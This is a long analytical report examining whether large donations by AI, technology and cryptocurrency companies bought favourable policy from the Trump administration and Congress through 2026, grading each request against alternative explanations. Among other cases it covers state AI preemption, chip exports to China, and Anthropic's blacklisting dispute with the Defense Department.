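| Financial Times | At least 30 who benefited; total examined not given | Legal relief, pardons and favourable policy changes |
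| Moore | More than 150 top donors to the inauguration and ballroom | Regulatory changes, legal relief, ambassadorships and favourable laws |
| Public Citizen | 58 companies that gave to the inauguration while facing federal enforcement; 17 benefited | An agency dropping or pausing an investigation or lawsuit |

The New York Times tally has an important advantage over a list of suspicious cases because the reporters started with donors rather than with people who had benefited. They included everyone whom official filings showed to have given at least $250,000 to the inauguration or MAGA Inc., then added donors to other causes whom they could identify. They asked the donors they identified as beneficiaries to respond, and some said they had not benefited.

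But their definition is wide. A company counts if its industry gained, even if the company received nothing. Access counts too, and at least 100 of the donors had attended exclusive events with Trump or travelled abroad with him. Some of these events were donor dinners, including one for people who had given at least $2.5 million to the ballroom. Because the measure includes such dinners, donors will almost always do better on it than non-donors.

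One of Moore's examples is an exemption from an air pollution rule that Trump granted in July 2025 to Louisiana facilities owned by DuPont and Dow Chemical. Both companies had given to the inauguration. Moore also cites a provision that will delay Medicare price negotiations for some drugs, including one made by Merck, another inaugural donor. A gift to the president is less likely to have caused the Medicare provision, because Congress passed it, whereas a president can grant such an exemption alone.

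Campaign Legal Center's *Exposing President Trump’s Pay-to-Play Administration* lists about three dozen cases that the group considers the most egregious. The group claims that large inaugural donations "make federal investigations disappear". A list of the worst cases cannot establish this, because it leaves out donors who got nothing and companies whose investigations ended without a donation.

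### Why "more than half benefited" is hard to interpret

In the New York Times tally, 197 of the 346 donors (57%) benefited. Judging whether this is high would require the rate among similar companies that gave nothing.

Suppose 300 large companies donate to the president and 300 do not. The administration favours some industries, and 70% of companies in those industries benefit from its decisions, compared with 20% in other industries. Suppose also that donating has no effect on whether a company benefits.

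| | Donors that benefited | Non-donors that benefited |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured industries | 140 of 200 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Other industries | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All companies | 160 of 300 (53%) | 110 of 300 (37%) |

No company gained anything by donating, even though a newspaper could truthfully report that 53% of donors benefited, compared with 37% of non-donors. The gap exists only because companies in the favoured industries were more likely to donate. A fair test would compare donors with non-donors in the same industry, matched on size and other features.

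The same problem could hide a real effect. If companies gave mostly because they were in trouble with the government, donors might do no better overall than non-donors, even if their gifts had helped.

The Financial Times reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, dropped or quickly settled cases against at least 10 cryptocurrency companies in 2025, including some with no recorded donations to Trump. Trump had promised during his campaign to support the industry. The venture capitalist Tim Draper said he gave $1 million to MAGA Inc. partly because the country "needed a more business-friendly SEC". He may have been supporting a policy he already expected.

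None of the four tallies compares donors with matched non-donors. The tariff study is the best comparison of this kind, but it covers older donations to different recipients.

### Comparing enforcement cases

Public Citizen tracks federal enforcement against companies whether or not they donated, which allows a rough comparison of donors with non-donors. Its spring 2025 list of inaugural donors included 58 companies that faced at least 88 investigations, lawsuits or other actions when Trump took office. Agencies had since dropped cases against 11 of them and paused cases against six. Rick Claypool, a researcher at the group, said such donors "are trying to buy good will".

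The 17 companies are 29% of the 58. But agencies were also dropping cases against many other companies. According to Public Citizen's *Enforcement Actions Against Over 100 Corporations Stopped by Trump*, agencies had stopped 109 of nearly 500 tracked actions by about the same time.

| | Inaugural donors | All tracked companies |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a case dropped or paused | 17 of 58 (29%) | Just over 100 of about 420 (about 25%) |
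| Actions dropped or paused | 18 of 88 (20%) | 109 of nearly 500 (about 22%) |

The 18 actions come from Public Citizen's table, where one entry records only a partial retreat. Donors did no better than everyone else when the results are counted by action, and slightly better when they are counted by company. The company-level gap is small enough to be chance, and donors also faced more actions each, which gave them more opportunities to have at least one dropped.

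The six pauses all followed general orders. For example, the administration froze every case at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which affected Meta and Walmart, and halted enforcement of the law against bribing foreign officials, which affected Pfizer, Toyota and Ericsson. Non-donors with similar cases also benefited. Donors could have helped bring about these orders, but the number of paused cases is not evidence that they did.

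This comparison is too crude to rule out favours. It does not match companies by industry or by the strength of the case against them, and it covers only the first few months of the term. It also counts a minor inquiry and a billion-dollar lawsuit equally, so it would miss it if the most valuable decisions went to donors. In January 2026, Public Citizen's *Canceled Corporate Enforcement* estimated that at least 18 companies had avoided $3.1 billion in penalties. The SEC's case against Ripple, a cryptocurrency company that had given $4.9 million to the inauguration, accounted for 58% of that sum.

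By then, agencies had cancelled or frozen 159 enforcement actions against 166 companies. Public Citizen found that 55 of the companies had ties to the administration, including 31 that had given to the inauguration or the ballroom. The other two-thirds had no known ties.

### Individual cases and the replies

Some of the decisions that came soon after large donations concerned one person or a very small industry, so a general retreat from enforcement cannot explain them all.

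Extremity Care makes expensive bandages from human tissue. The Biden administration had planned to limit Medicare's coverage of them. The company, its owners and its affiliates gave MAGA Inc. $15 million in early 2025, by the Financial Times' count, and one of its executives lobbied Trump at a donor dinner that March. In April the Trump administration said it would delay the limits. The delay also helped the company's competitors, but few donors have such a narrow interest in a single rule.

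Elizabeth Fago gave $1 million to MAGA Inc. and attended a donor dinner with Trump. Less than three weeks after the dinner, Trump pardoned her son, Paul Walczak, who had been sentenced to 18 months in prison for employment tax crimes. The pardon also spared him nearly $4.4 million in restitution.

A donation's timing alone is weak evidence that it influenced a decision. With hundreds of donors and thousands of decisions, some gifts will come shortly before favourable ones by coincidence, and people waiting for a decision have the most reason to give. Trump has also pardoned many people with no record of donating to him.

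A favourable decision is more telling when officials depart from their usual procedure to make it. Isabela Herrera gave MAGA Inc. $2.5 million in late 2024, while the Justice Department was prosecuting her father, the banker Julio Herrera Velutini, for trying to bribe the governor of Puerto Rico. Senior officials later approved a plea to a misdemeanour and overruled career prosecutors who wanted a harsher sentence. John Keller, who had overseen the division handling the case, told Yourish and colleagues that it appeared to be "another example of political considerations dictating the outcome". The Justice Department said it had settled the case through the proper channels and that no donation had influenced it. Herrera Velutini had also hired one of Trump's former personal lawyers, so any influence he had may not have come from the donation.

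The administration denies that donors receive special treatment. Abigail Jackson, a White House spokesperson, told the Financial Times that such allegations "lack any basis in reality" and that Trump decides according to the interests of the American people. Another spokesperson, Liz Huston, said that donors who support him "should be celebrated, not attacked". An SEC spokesman said politics had nothing to do with its decisions to end cryptocurrency cases, which followed legal views that officials had long expressed in public. Palantir told a Democratic senator that it had neither sought nor been offered special consideration for its gift to the ballroom.

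Several donors have fared badly. Merck and Johnson & Johnson gave to the inauguration and then faced tariffs and pressure to cut drug prices. Zuckerberg lobbied Trump to end a federal antitrust lawsuit against Meta, but the government took the case to trial, where a judge ruled in Meta's favour. Pilgrim's Pride, the largest inaugural donor, benefited when the administration withdrew a proposed rule on salmonella in poultry. But Trump later told the Justice Department, in November 2025, to investigate its parent company, JBS, and three other meat packers over beef prices.

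These setbacks show that a large gift does not guarantee protection, but the donors might have fared even worse without it. Three people familiar with the fundraising told Yourish and colleagues that companies feared angering Trump by giving nothing or less than their rivals. The tariff study gives this fear some support because it found a penalty for supporting Democrats, but it did not test whether companies suffered for giving nothing.

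## What AI donors wanted from Washington and what they got

Tallies of donors who benefited mix many industries and kinds of favour, so following each request separately is a closer test of whether donations bought influence. If officials supported a request before any donations, or gave the same thing to companies that had donated nothing, the donations probably had little effect. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, AI donors wanted him and Congress to override state AI laws, allow chip sales to China, exempt electronics from tariffs, end antitrust cases and award federal contracts.

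### The Senate's 99–1 vote

OpenAI and Google had argued that Washington should stop states from regulating AI, because a patchwork of rules could hamper innovation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill. Such budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but their provisions must concern money, so Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal infrastructure funds. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) puts those funds at $500 million. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, objected that the wording held $42 billion in broadband funding hostage, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

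Most Democrats opposed the moratorium, so it needed nearly every Republican vote. Several of the party's senators resisted, above all Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect children online and her state's music industry. She and Ted Cruz, who led the push for the moratorium, agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name or likeness. Campaigners in both parties attacked it. A group of 140 mostly left-leaning organisations argued that its vague wording would let technology companies challenge nearly any state law. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, said he had called Blackburn about removing the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also opposed it.

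Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. A person with knowledge of the matter told Perrigo and Chow that Tillis, voting after 4 a.m., may have done so by mistake.

Fewer senators objected to the moratorium than the margin suggests. Republican leaders gave up once they saw that they lacked the votes, after which their colleagues had little reason to defend it. The donors still lost, even though the industry had lobbied hard for the moratorium and Google, Meta, Amazon and Altman had each given at least $1 million to the inauguration about six months earlier.

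The donors had given this money to the president's side, not to senators, so the vote is weak evidence of what money aimed at Congress could achieve. Leading the Future did not register as a super PAC until the following month.

### Preemption after the vote

In November 2025, Republicans tried again to block enforcement of state AI laws, circulating new legislative language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Their leaders considered attaching it to the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the compromise text they released in early December. Trump then acted without Congress, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed.

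| Date | Step | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 | Threat of federal lawsuits and loss of some broadband money |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None |
| 14 May 2026 | Colorado replaces its AI Act while lawsuits are pending | Colorado's law becomes weaker |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) seeks comment on a policy statement about preemption | None yet |
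| 19 November 2026 | Congresswoman Lori Trahan proposes to keep stronger state laws | None yet |

The executive order directed the attorney general to form a team of lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. States whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome would also lose access to part of the federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC made the same objection to the FTC's proposal, under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

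A state may still back down to avoid a lawsuit. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. EPIC complained that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The rewrite is the clearest gain opponents of state regulation have made, but the lawsuits may not be the only cause. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had doubts about the law when he signed it in 2024, and the state had already postponed it once.

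Trump also wanted light regulation before most of the AI money arrived. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. In July 2025, before Leading the Future existed, Trump called for a single federal standard that would override the states. The inaugural gifts had arrived by then, and Brockman's $25 million for MAGA Inc. came in the five months before the December order. A donor could therefore have influenced the order's timing or wording, but no public evidence shows that one did. The order also applied to every AI company, including Anthropic, which had opposed the moratorium.

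Congress has meanwhile moved towards a narrower bill. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

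Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

Trahan's November proposal calls for "floor preemption", under which a federal rule sets a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, for example, a state could keep a three-day deadline but not a 30-day one. Ordinary preemption would override both. Under floor preemption, developers would still face different rules in different states, which is what Leading the Future's donors wanted to avoid.

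Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so Trahan will have more bargaining power. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that Trump can veto a bill he considers too strict. Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, and expects the patchwork of state laws to continue. Other news could have contributed to the fall, but investors seem to think the change of majority matters. It should have worried them less if donors had secured the policies they wanted by supporting candidates of both parties.

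Leading the Future's donors entered December 2026 without the law they wanted. Trahan's proposal for floor preemption is closer to Public First's aims, but it is weak evidence that Public First's money worked. She published it 16 days after her party won the House, and the new majority alone could explain it.

### Chips for China

Nvidia, which gave $1 million to the inauguration and later committed $25 million to the ballroom, wanted to sell AI chips in China. Despite its inauguration gift, the Commerce Department began in April 2025 to require a licence for sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments.

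Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July 2025, and within days the company announced that the government had promised it licences to sell chips to China. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

The administration's earlier views cannot easily explain its July decision, because it had blocked the sales three months before. There is also no non-donor to compare with Nvidia, because AMD, the other main American maker of such chips, gave $1 million to MAGA Inc.

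There are two good alternative explanations for the H20 decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked it to talks in which the United States wanted China to resume exports of rare-earth magnets. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival.

The revenue share was also far larger than the gifts. If Nvidia sold $2 billion of H20 chips, the government would receive $300 million, or 300 times what the company had given to the inauguration. An official who wanted something in return for a licence could get much more through a revenue share than through a donation. Huang's access to Trump may well have helped, but he could probably have had that access without donating.

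The next major decision went against Nvidia. Chinese companies had been using its chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia had made its ballroom commitment before the rule took effect.

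The rule tightened chip controls, which Anthropic, a large donor on the other side, had campaigned for. But many members of Congress and security officials had supported such controls for years, and the administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so the rule is no better evidence of Anthropic's influence than the December 2025 order is of OpenAI's.

### Tariffs on electronics

Apple makes most of its products in Asia, so it had much to lose from the tariffs that Trump announced in April 2025. Within days the rate on many Chinese goods had risen to 125%. On 11 April the administration exempted smartphones, computers, chips and some other electronics from these tariffs. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also stood to gain from the exemption.

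The exemption covered types of product, so importers could use it whether or not they had donated. By contrast, officials approved or rejected each application for the first-term exemptions that Fotak and colleagues studied. Trump had also spared smartphones and laptops in 2019, when he dropped a planned tariff before it took effect, and a sharp rise in phone prices would have been unpopular with voters. Apple's lobbying may have influenced the decision, but its rivals received the same relief.

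The relief did not end the pressure on Apple either. In May 2025 Trump threatened a tariff of at least 25% on iPhones made abroad. That August, he announced a tariff of about 100% on imported chips but promised to exempt companies that were building in the United States. At the same event, Apple pledged to invest another $100 billion in the country, and Cook gave Trump a glass plaque on a gold base. Here too, the public price of relief was much higher than $1 million, and Trump could present the investment to voters as a success.

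### Antitrust cases against Google and Meta

Google and Meta each gave to the inauguration while the government was trying to break them up. The administration could have dropped both cases without asking Congress.

The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in 2020, during Trump's first term, and a judge ruled in 2024 that the company had an illegal monopoly. In March 2025, Trump's new officials kept the Biden administration's demand that Google sell its Chrome browser. They also won a separate case over online advertising that April, and then asked the court to make Google sell its advertising exchange.

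Google did get one concession when the department withdrew its demand that the company sell its stakes in AI developers and asked only for notice of future investments. Anthropic, in which Google held one of these stakes, had told the court that losing Google as an investor would help larger competitors. The department said a forced sale could have unintended effects on a fast-changing industry. A wish to favour donors could explain the decision, but so could the administration's policy of promoting American AI. Anthropic's gift to the inauguration also did not prevent a later dispute between the company and the administration.

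In September 2025 a federal judge refused to order Google to sell Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had given Google new competition. The ruling helped Google, but the administration had asked for the sale.

Meta had even less success with the administration. The FTC had sued it in 2020, during Trump's first term, over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Zuckerberg lobbied Trump to settle, and according to the Wall Street Journal, Meta offered first $450 million and later about $1 billion. The FTC wanted at least $18 billion and went to trial in April 2025. Meta won in November, and the agency appealed. Trump's officials continued the case despite Meta's gift, which makes it hard to argue that the gift bought a favour.

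### Federal AI contracts

By July 2025 the Defense Department had awarded AI agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Musk had spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, while Altman and Google had each given $1 million to the inauguration. If officials had been rewarding donors in proportion to their gifts, xAI's agreement should have been larger than the others.

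All four also had some link to a donation, since the inaugural committee recorded one from Anthropic. The awards are therefore no evidence of how the department would have treated a company that gave nothing. The developers' capability is enough to explain why the department chose them. They were among the few that could supply leading AI models, and American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, when Biden was president.

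### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

The government's later treatment of Anthropic is a possible test of whether it punishes companies for not donating. Most of the facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to make Claude available "for all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance, and it considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

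Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring the company essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and banned military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the same day.

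Within hours, Amodei sent staff a 1,600-word message about the dispute, which The Information, a technology news site, published on 4 March. He wrote that one of the "real reasons" the administration disliked Anthropic was that "we haven't donated to Trump (while OpenAI/Greg have donated a lot)". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* includes the quotation and attributes the $25 million gift to Brockman and his wife together. Amodei listed four other reasons: Anthropic had not praised Trump the way people praise a dictator, had supported AI regulation, had told the truth about issues such as job losses, and had kept to its two restrictions.

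The donation claim is wrong on two details. Anthropic had given to Trump's inauguration, though far less than $25 million, and the money from OpenAI's leaders was their own, not the company's.

Amodei soon apologised for the message's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) and wrote that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He did not discuss the point about donations separately. Semafor reported that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute, so the leak may have made a settlement harder. But the message did not cause the formal designation, because Hegseth had signed it on 3 March, the day before the message was published, and Lin found no sign that officials had known of the message by then.

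The government gave other reasons, and none of the statements below mentions donations. A senior official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote the memo justifying the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and he complained that the company had become increasingly hostile through the press. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company".

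Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Anthropic could not change or shut down Claude once the department had installed it, and the department had accepted the company's restrictions for two years while giving the company a high security clearance. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally named Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic and did not really fear sabotage.

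A federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, upholding a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a restricted model might fail during an operation, and it rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Trump had appointed both judges in the majority, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* notes. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

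The courts disagree about whether the government punished Anthropic for what it said. Neither court based its decision on donations the company had not made.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI does not show whether donations or the contract dispute led to the designation, because the companies differed on both. Besides the difference in their leaders' donations, OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, with some safeguards, and Anthropic had rejected it. Separating the two explanations would require a large donor that refused the wording or a non-donor that accepted it. Hegseth's ultimatum favours the contract explanation, since he told Anthropic what it had to do to avoid the designation and did not ask for money.

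Earlier events support the same conclusion. Anthropic received its $200 million agreement in July 2025, when its gifts to Trump's causes were already much smaller than those of its rivals' leaders. When Sacks attacked the company that October, he accused it of seeking regulatory capture, Fortune (2025) reported. His complaint was therefore about its policy positions. Amodei responded with a public statement (2025) stressing his agreement with Vice President JD Vance.

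Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit in February 2026, the same month as Hegseth's ultimatum, and officials may have seen the gift as support for their opponents. Fotak and colleagues found that companies that gave to Democrats won fewer tariff exemptions. But Public First supports candidates of both parties, and officials did not list the gift among their reasons. The dispute is good evidence that the government will use its power against a company that publicly defies it, but weak evidence that a donation would have prevented the government from doing so.

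The government was not consistently hostile to Anthropic. By April 2026 White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Mythos, the company's new model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. The government wanted the technology enough to overlook the dispute and the lack of large gifts.

### New burdens on donors

The administration has imposed some costs on the companies that gave most. In September 2025 Trump set a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which technology companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta use to hire skilled foreign workers. The fee applied to companies whether or not they had donated.

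On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The government is due to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

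Donors who wanted as little oversight as possible did not get it. But voluntary commitments are much weaker than the laws some states have considered, and companies may accept them in the hope of avoiding stricter rules. The accord placed the same duties on Nvidia, one of the largest ballroom donors, as on Anthropic, which was still in court against the government.

### Grading the requests

In the table, "consistent with purchase" means that donors received something officials had recently opposed and that no comparable non-donor is known to have received. It does not mean that a donation caused the decision. "Explained as well by policy" covers decisions that officials already favoured or had a strong public reason to make. "Contrary to purchase" means that donors failed to get what they wanted or faced a new burden.

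| Request or issue | Main donors who wanted it | Outcome by December 2026 | Same for non-donors? | Earlier official view | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law overriding state AI rules | OpenAI and its leaders, Google, Andreessen Horowitz | Senate removed the moratorium 99–1; no law since | Yes | House Republicans in favour, Senate divided | Contrary to purchase |
| Executive action against state AI laws | The same group | Order, lawsuits and an FTC proposal | Yes | Trump already favoured light regulation | Explained as well by policy |
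| Chip sales to China | Nvidia, AMD | Licences promised in return for a share of revenue | No comparable non-donor | Opposed in April 2025 | Consistent with purchase |
| Freedom to supply data centres that serve Chinese companies | Nvidia | New licence rule | Yes | Divided | Contrary to purchase |
| Tighter chip controls | Anthropic | The same licence rule | Yes | Many security officials in favour | Explained as well by policy |
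| Tariff relief for electronics | Apple and other technology companies | Exemption in April 2025, then new threats | Yes | Trump had spared phones and laptops in 2019 | Explained as well by policy |
| An end to antitrust cases | Google, Meta | Government continued both | Not comparable | Trump's first administration began both | Contrary to purchase |
| Google's stakes in AI developers | Google, Anthropic | Government dropped its demand for a sale | Not comparable | Biden's officials had sought a sale | Explained as well by policy |
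| Defense Department AI agreements | OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic | Up to $200 million each | No clear non-donor | Agencies already used such models | Explained as well by policy |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Anthropic, a small donor to Trump's causes | Blacklisting, with the courts divided | OpenAI accepted different terms | Restrictions tolerated until late 2025 | Explained as well by policy |
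| Freedom from federal safety oversight | Leading the Future's donors | Voluntary commitments with deadlines | Yes, for the six companies | Administration had favoured light regulation | Contrary to purchase |

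## What the cryptocurrency industry's campaign money achieved

When Leading the Future registered in August 2025, its donors had good reason to expect that election spending would help them in Congress. The cryptocurrency industry had spent heavily on the 2024 elections, claimed credit for defeating one of its strongest critics, and got a law it wanted less than nine months after the vote. The AI network also shares a leader with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. The Republic's *Crypto spent millions to defeat Sherrod Brown and elect allies* identifies Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, as Fairshake's spokesperson.

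### Fairshake's 2024 campaign

Fairshake works through two affiliates, Defend American Jobs for Republicans and Protect Progress for Democrats (FinTech Weekly). It spent more than $100 million on House and Senate candidates in the 2024 elections (Washington Examiner, *Crypto PACs still targeting Sherrod Brown even after he softened criticism*). Public Citizen calculated that the cryptocurrency industry supplied 44% of all corporate money in those elections (cited in Washington Examiner, *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill*).

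One early target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman who ran for the Senate in California. Fairshake spent $10 million against her, and she lost the primary in March 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that she blamed an "onslaught of billionaires" and that a spokesperson for one of the cryptocurrency super PACs thanked her for the credit.

The industry's main target was Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Banking Committee. He had called cryptocurrencies "speculative products run by reckless companies". Defend American Jobs spent $40 million to support his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, according to *Crypto PACs spend big on Ohio Senate race* (Tomlin, 2026). Brown lost, and Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that being anti-crypto was "a good way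 to end your career" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

Fairshake's claim is hard to verify. Trump carried Ohio by 11.2 percentage points in 2024, while Brown, a Democrat, lost by less than four. Brown could easily have lost even if the cryptocurrency industry had spent nothing, but the result was close enough that $40 million of advertising might have decided it.

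Brown's defeat also had a limited direct effect on the industry's bills. Republicans won the Senate by 53 seats to 47, so they would have taken over the Banking Committee even if he had kept his seat. The industry gained one friendly vote in place of a hostile one. His defeat could change policy further only by influencing legislators whom Fairshake had not attacked.

### How the threat is meant to work

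In Chamon and Kaplan's model, a group can gain influence from money it never spends. Suppose a Democrat in the House mildly opposes a cryptocurrency bill. She thinks that voting against it would raise her risk of a Fairshake campaign from 1% to 6%, and that such a campaign would cut her chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Voting no would therefore lower her chance of re-election by one percentage point on average (5% of 20). If hardly any of her voters care about the bill, she would lose almost nothing by voting yes, so Fairshake could gain her vote without spending any money in her district.

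Voters seem to care little about cryptocurrency. In a poll for the trade publication CoinDesk, only 1% of voters called it their top priority, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of the industry. The group also points out that the super PACs' advertisements never mention cryptocurrency. The super PACs can therefore threaten a politician even if voters don't agree with the donors. Advocates for the industry told the Associated Press that their influence comes from voters' opinions, not from spending, but the poll gives that view little support.

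Fairshake has publicised its money at moments when legislators were likely to notice. On 28 January 2026 it announced a fund of $193 million, a day before a Senate committee was due to amend and vote on the industry's main bill. The timing may have been partly routine, since super PACs had to file their year-end reports by 31 January. In September, days after Senate Democrats had blocked the same bill, it confirmed a $30 million campaign against Brown, who was running for the Senate again (Raw Story, *Panicked crypto bros lash out against familiar foe*). Brown had no vote on the bill, but the senators who had blocked it could see that Fairshake might spend against them too.

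A threat gives legislators a reason to cooperate only if cooperation protects them, and Fairshake has a poor record of sparing those who cooperate. Brown softened his criticism of cryptocurrency before the 2026 campaign, but the network still attacked him. In Nebraska, it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent who had spoken positively about cryptocurrency, because his opponent was an ally on the Banking Committee. The industry helped elect the Alabama Democrat Shomari Figures in 2024, but two years later it spent more than $200,000 opposing him and supporting his Republican rival. Democrats who saw these cases might conclude that voting with the industry would not protect them.

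### What Congress passed and what it blocked

The industry wanted two laws. Trump signed the first, the GENIUS Act, on 18 July 2025. It regulates stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The second, the Clarity Act, would set rules for the wider market. It would give most of the oversight to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the rest to the SEC, a much larger agency that pursued the industry aggressively under President Biden. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that critics saw this split as a way to avoid strict regulation, which the industry denied.

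Congress had voted on similar measures in May 2024, before Brown's defeat. One would have repealed an SEC accounting rule that discouraged banks from holding cryptocurrencies. The other, FIT21, was a forerunner of the Clarity Act.

| Measure | Chamber and date | For–against | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the SEC rule | Senate, May 2024 | 60–38 | 11, including one independent | 49 |
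| FIT21 | House, May 2024 | 279–136 | 71 | 208 |
| GENIUS Act | Senate, June 2025 | 68–30 | 18 | 50 |
| GENIUS Act | House, July 2025 | 308–122 | 102 | 206 |
| Clarity Act | House, July 2025 | 294–134 | 78 | 216 |
| Clarity Act | Senate, September 2026 | 49–50 (60 needed) | 0 | 49 |

In the last vote, on 15 September 2026, four Republicans and all the Democrats who voted opposed moving the bill forward, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The Revolving Door Project's *Analysis of the crypto industry’s contributions* reports that two Democrats with cryptocurrency backing had helped to get the bill out of committee earlier that year. Neither voted to advance it in the full Senate.

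The bill will expire on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins (Daodu, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*, 2026). Passage before then is possible but unlikely, according to a study by the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit and DefiLlama Research (Bulusu, *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*, 2026). Two House Democrats have raised the prospect of a revised bill (EconoTimes, *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027*, 1 December 2026). The industry may still get its law, but Democratic leaders in both chambers will have to agree.

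### Other explanations for the 2025 law

Republicans already supported the cryptocurrency industry's positions before Brown's defeat. In May 2024, every Republican senator voted to repeal the SEC rule, and nearly every House Republican who voted on FIT21 supported it. Bill Hagerty, the Republican sponsor of the GENIUS Act, received $98,000 from cryptocurrency executives in 2023 and 2024, but this is weak evidence that money changed his mind, because donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

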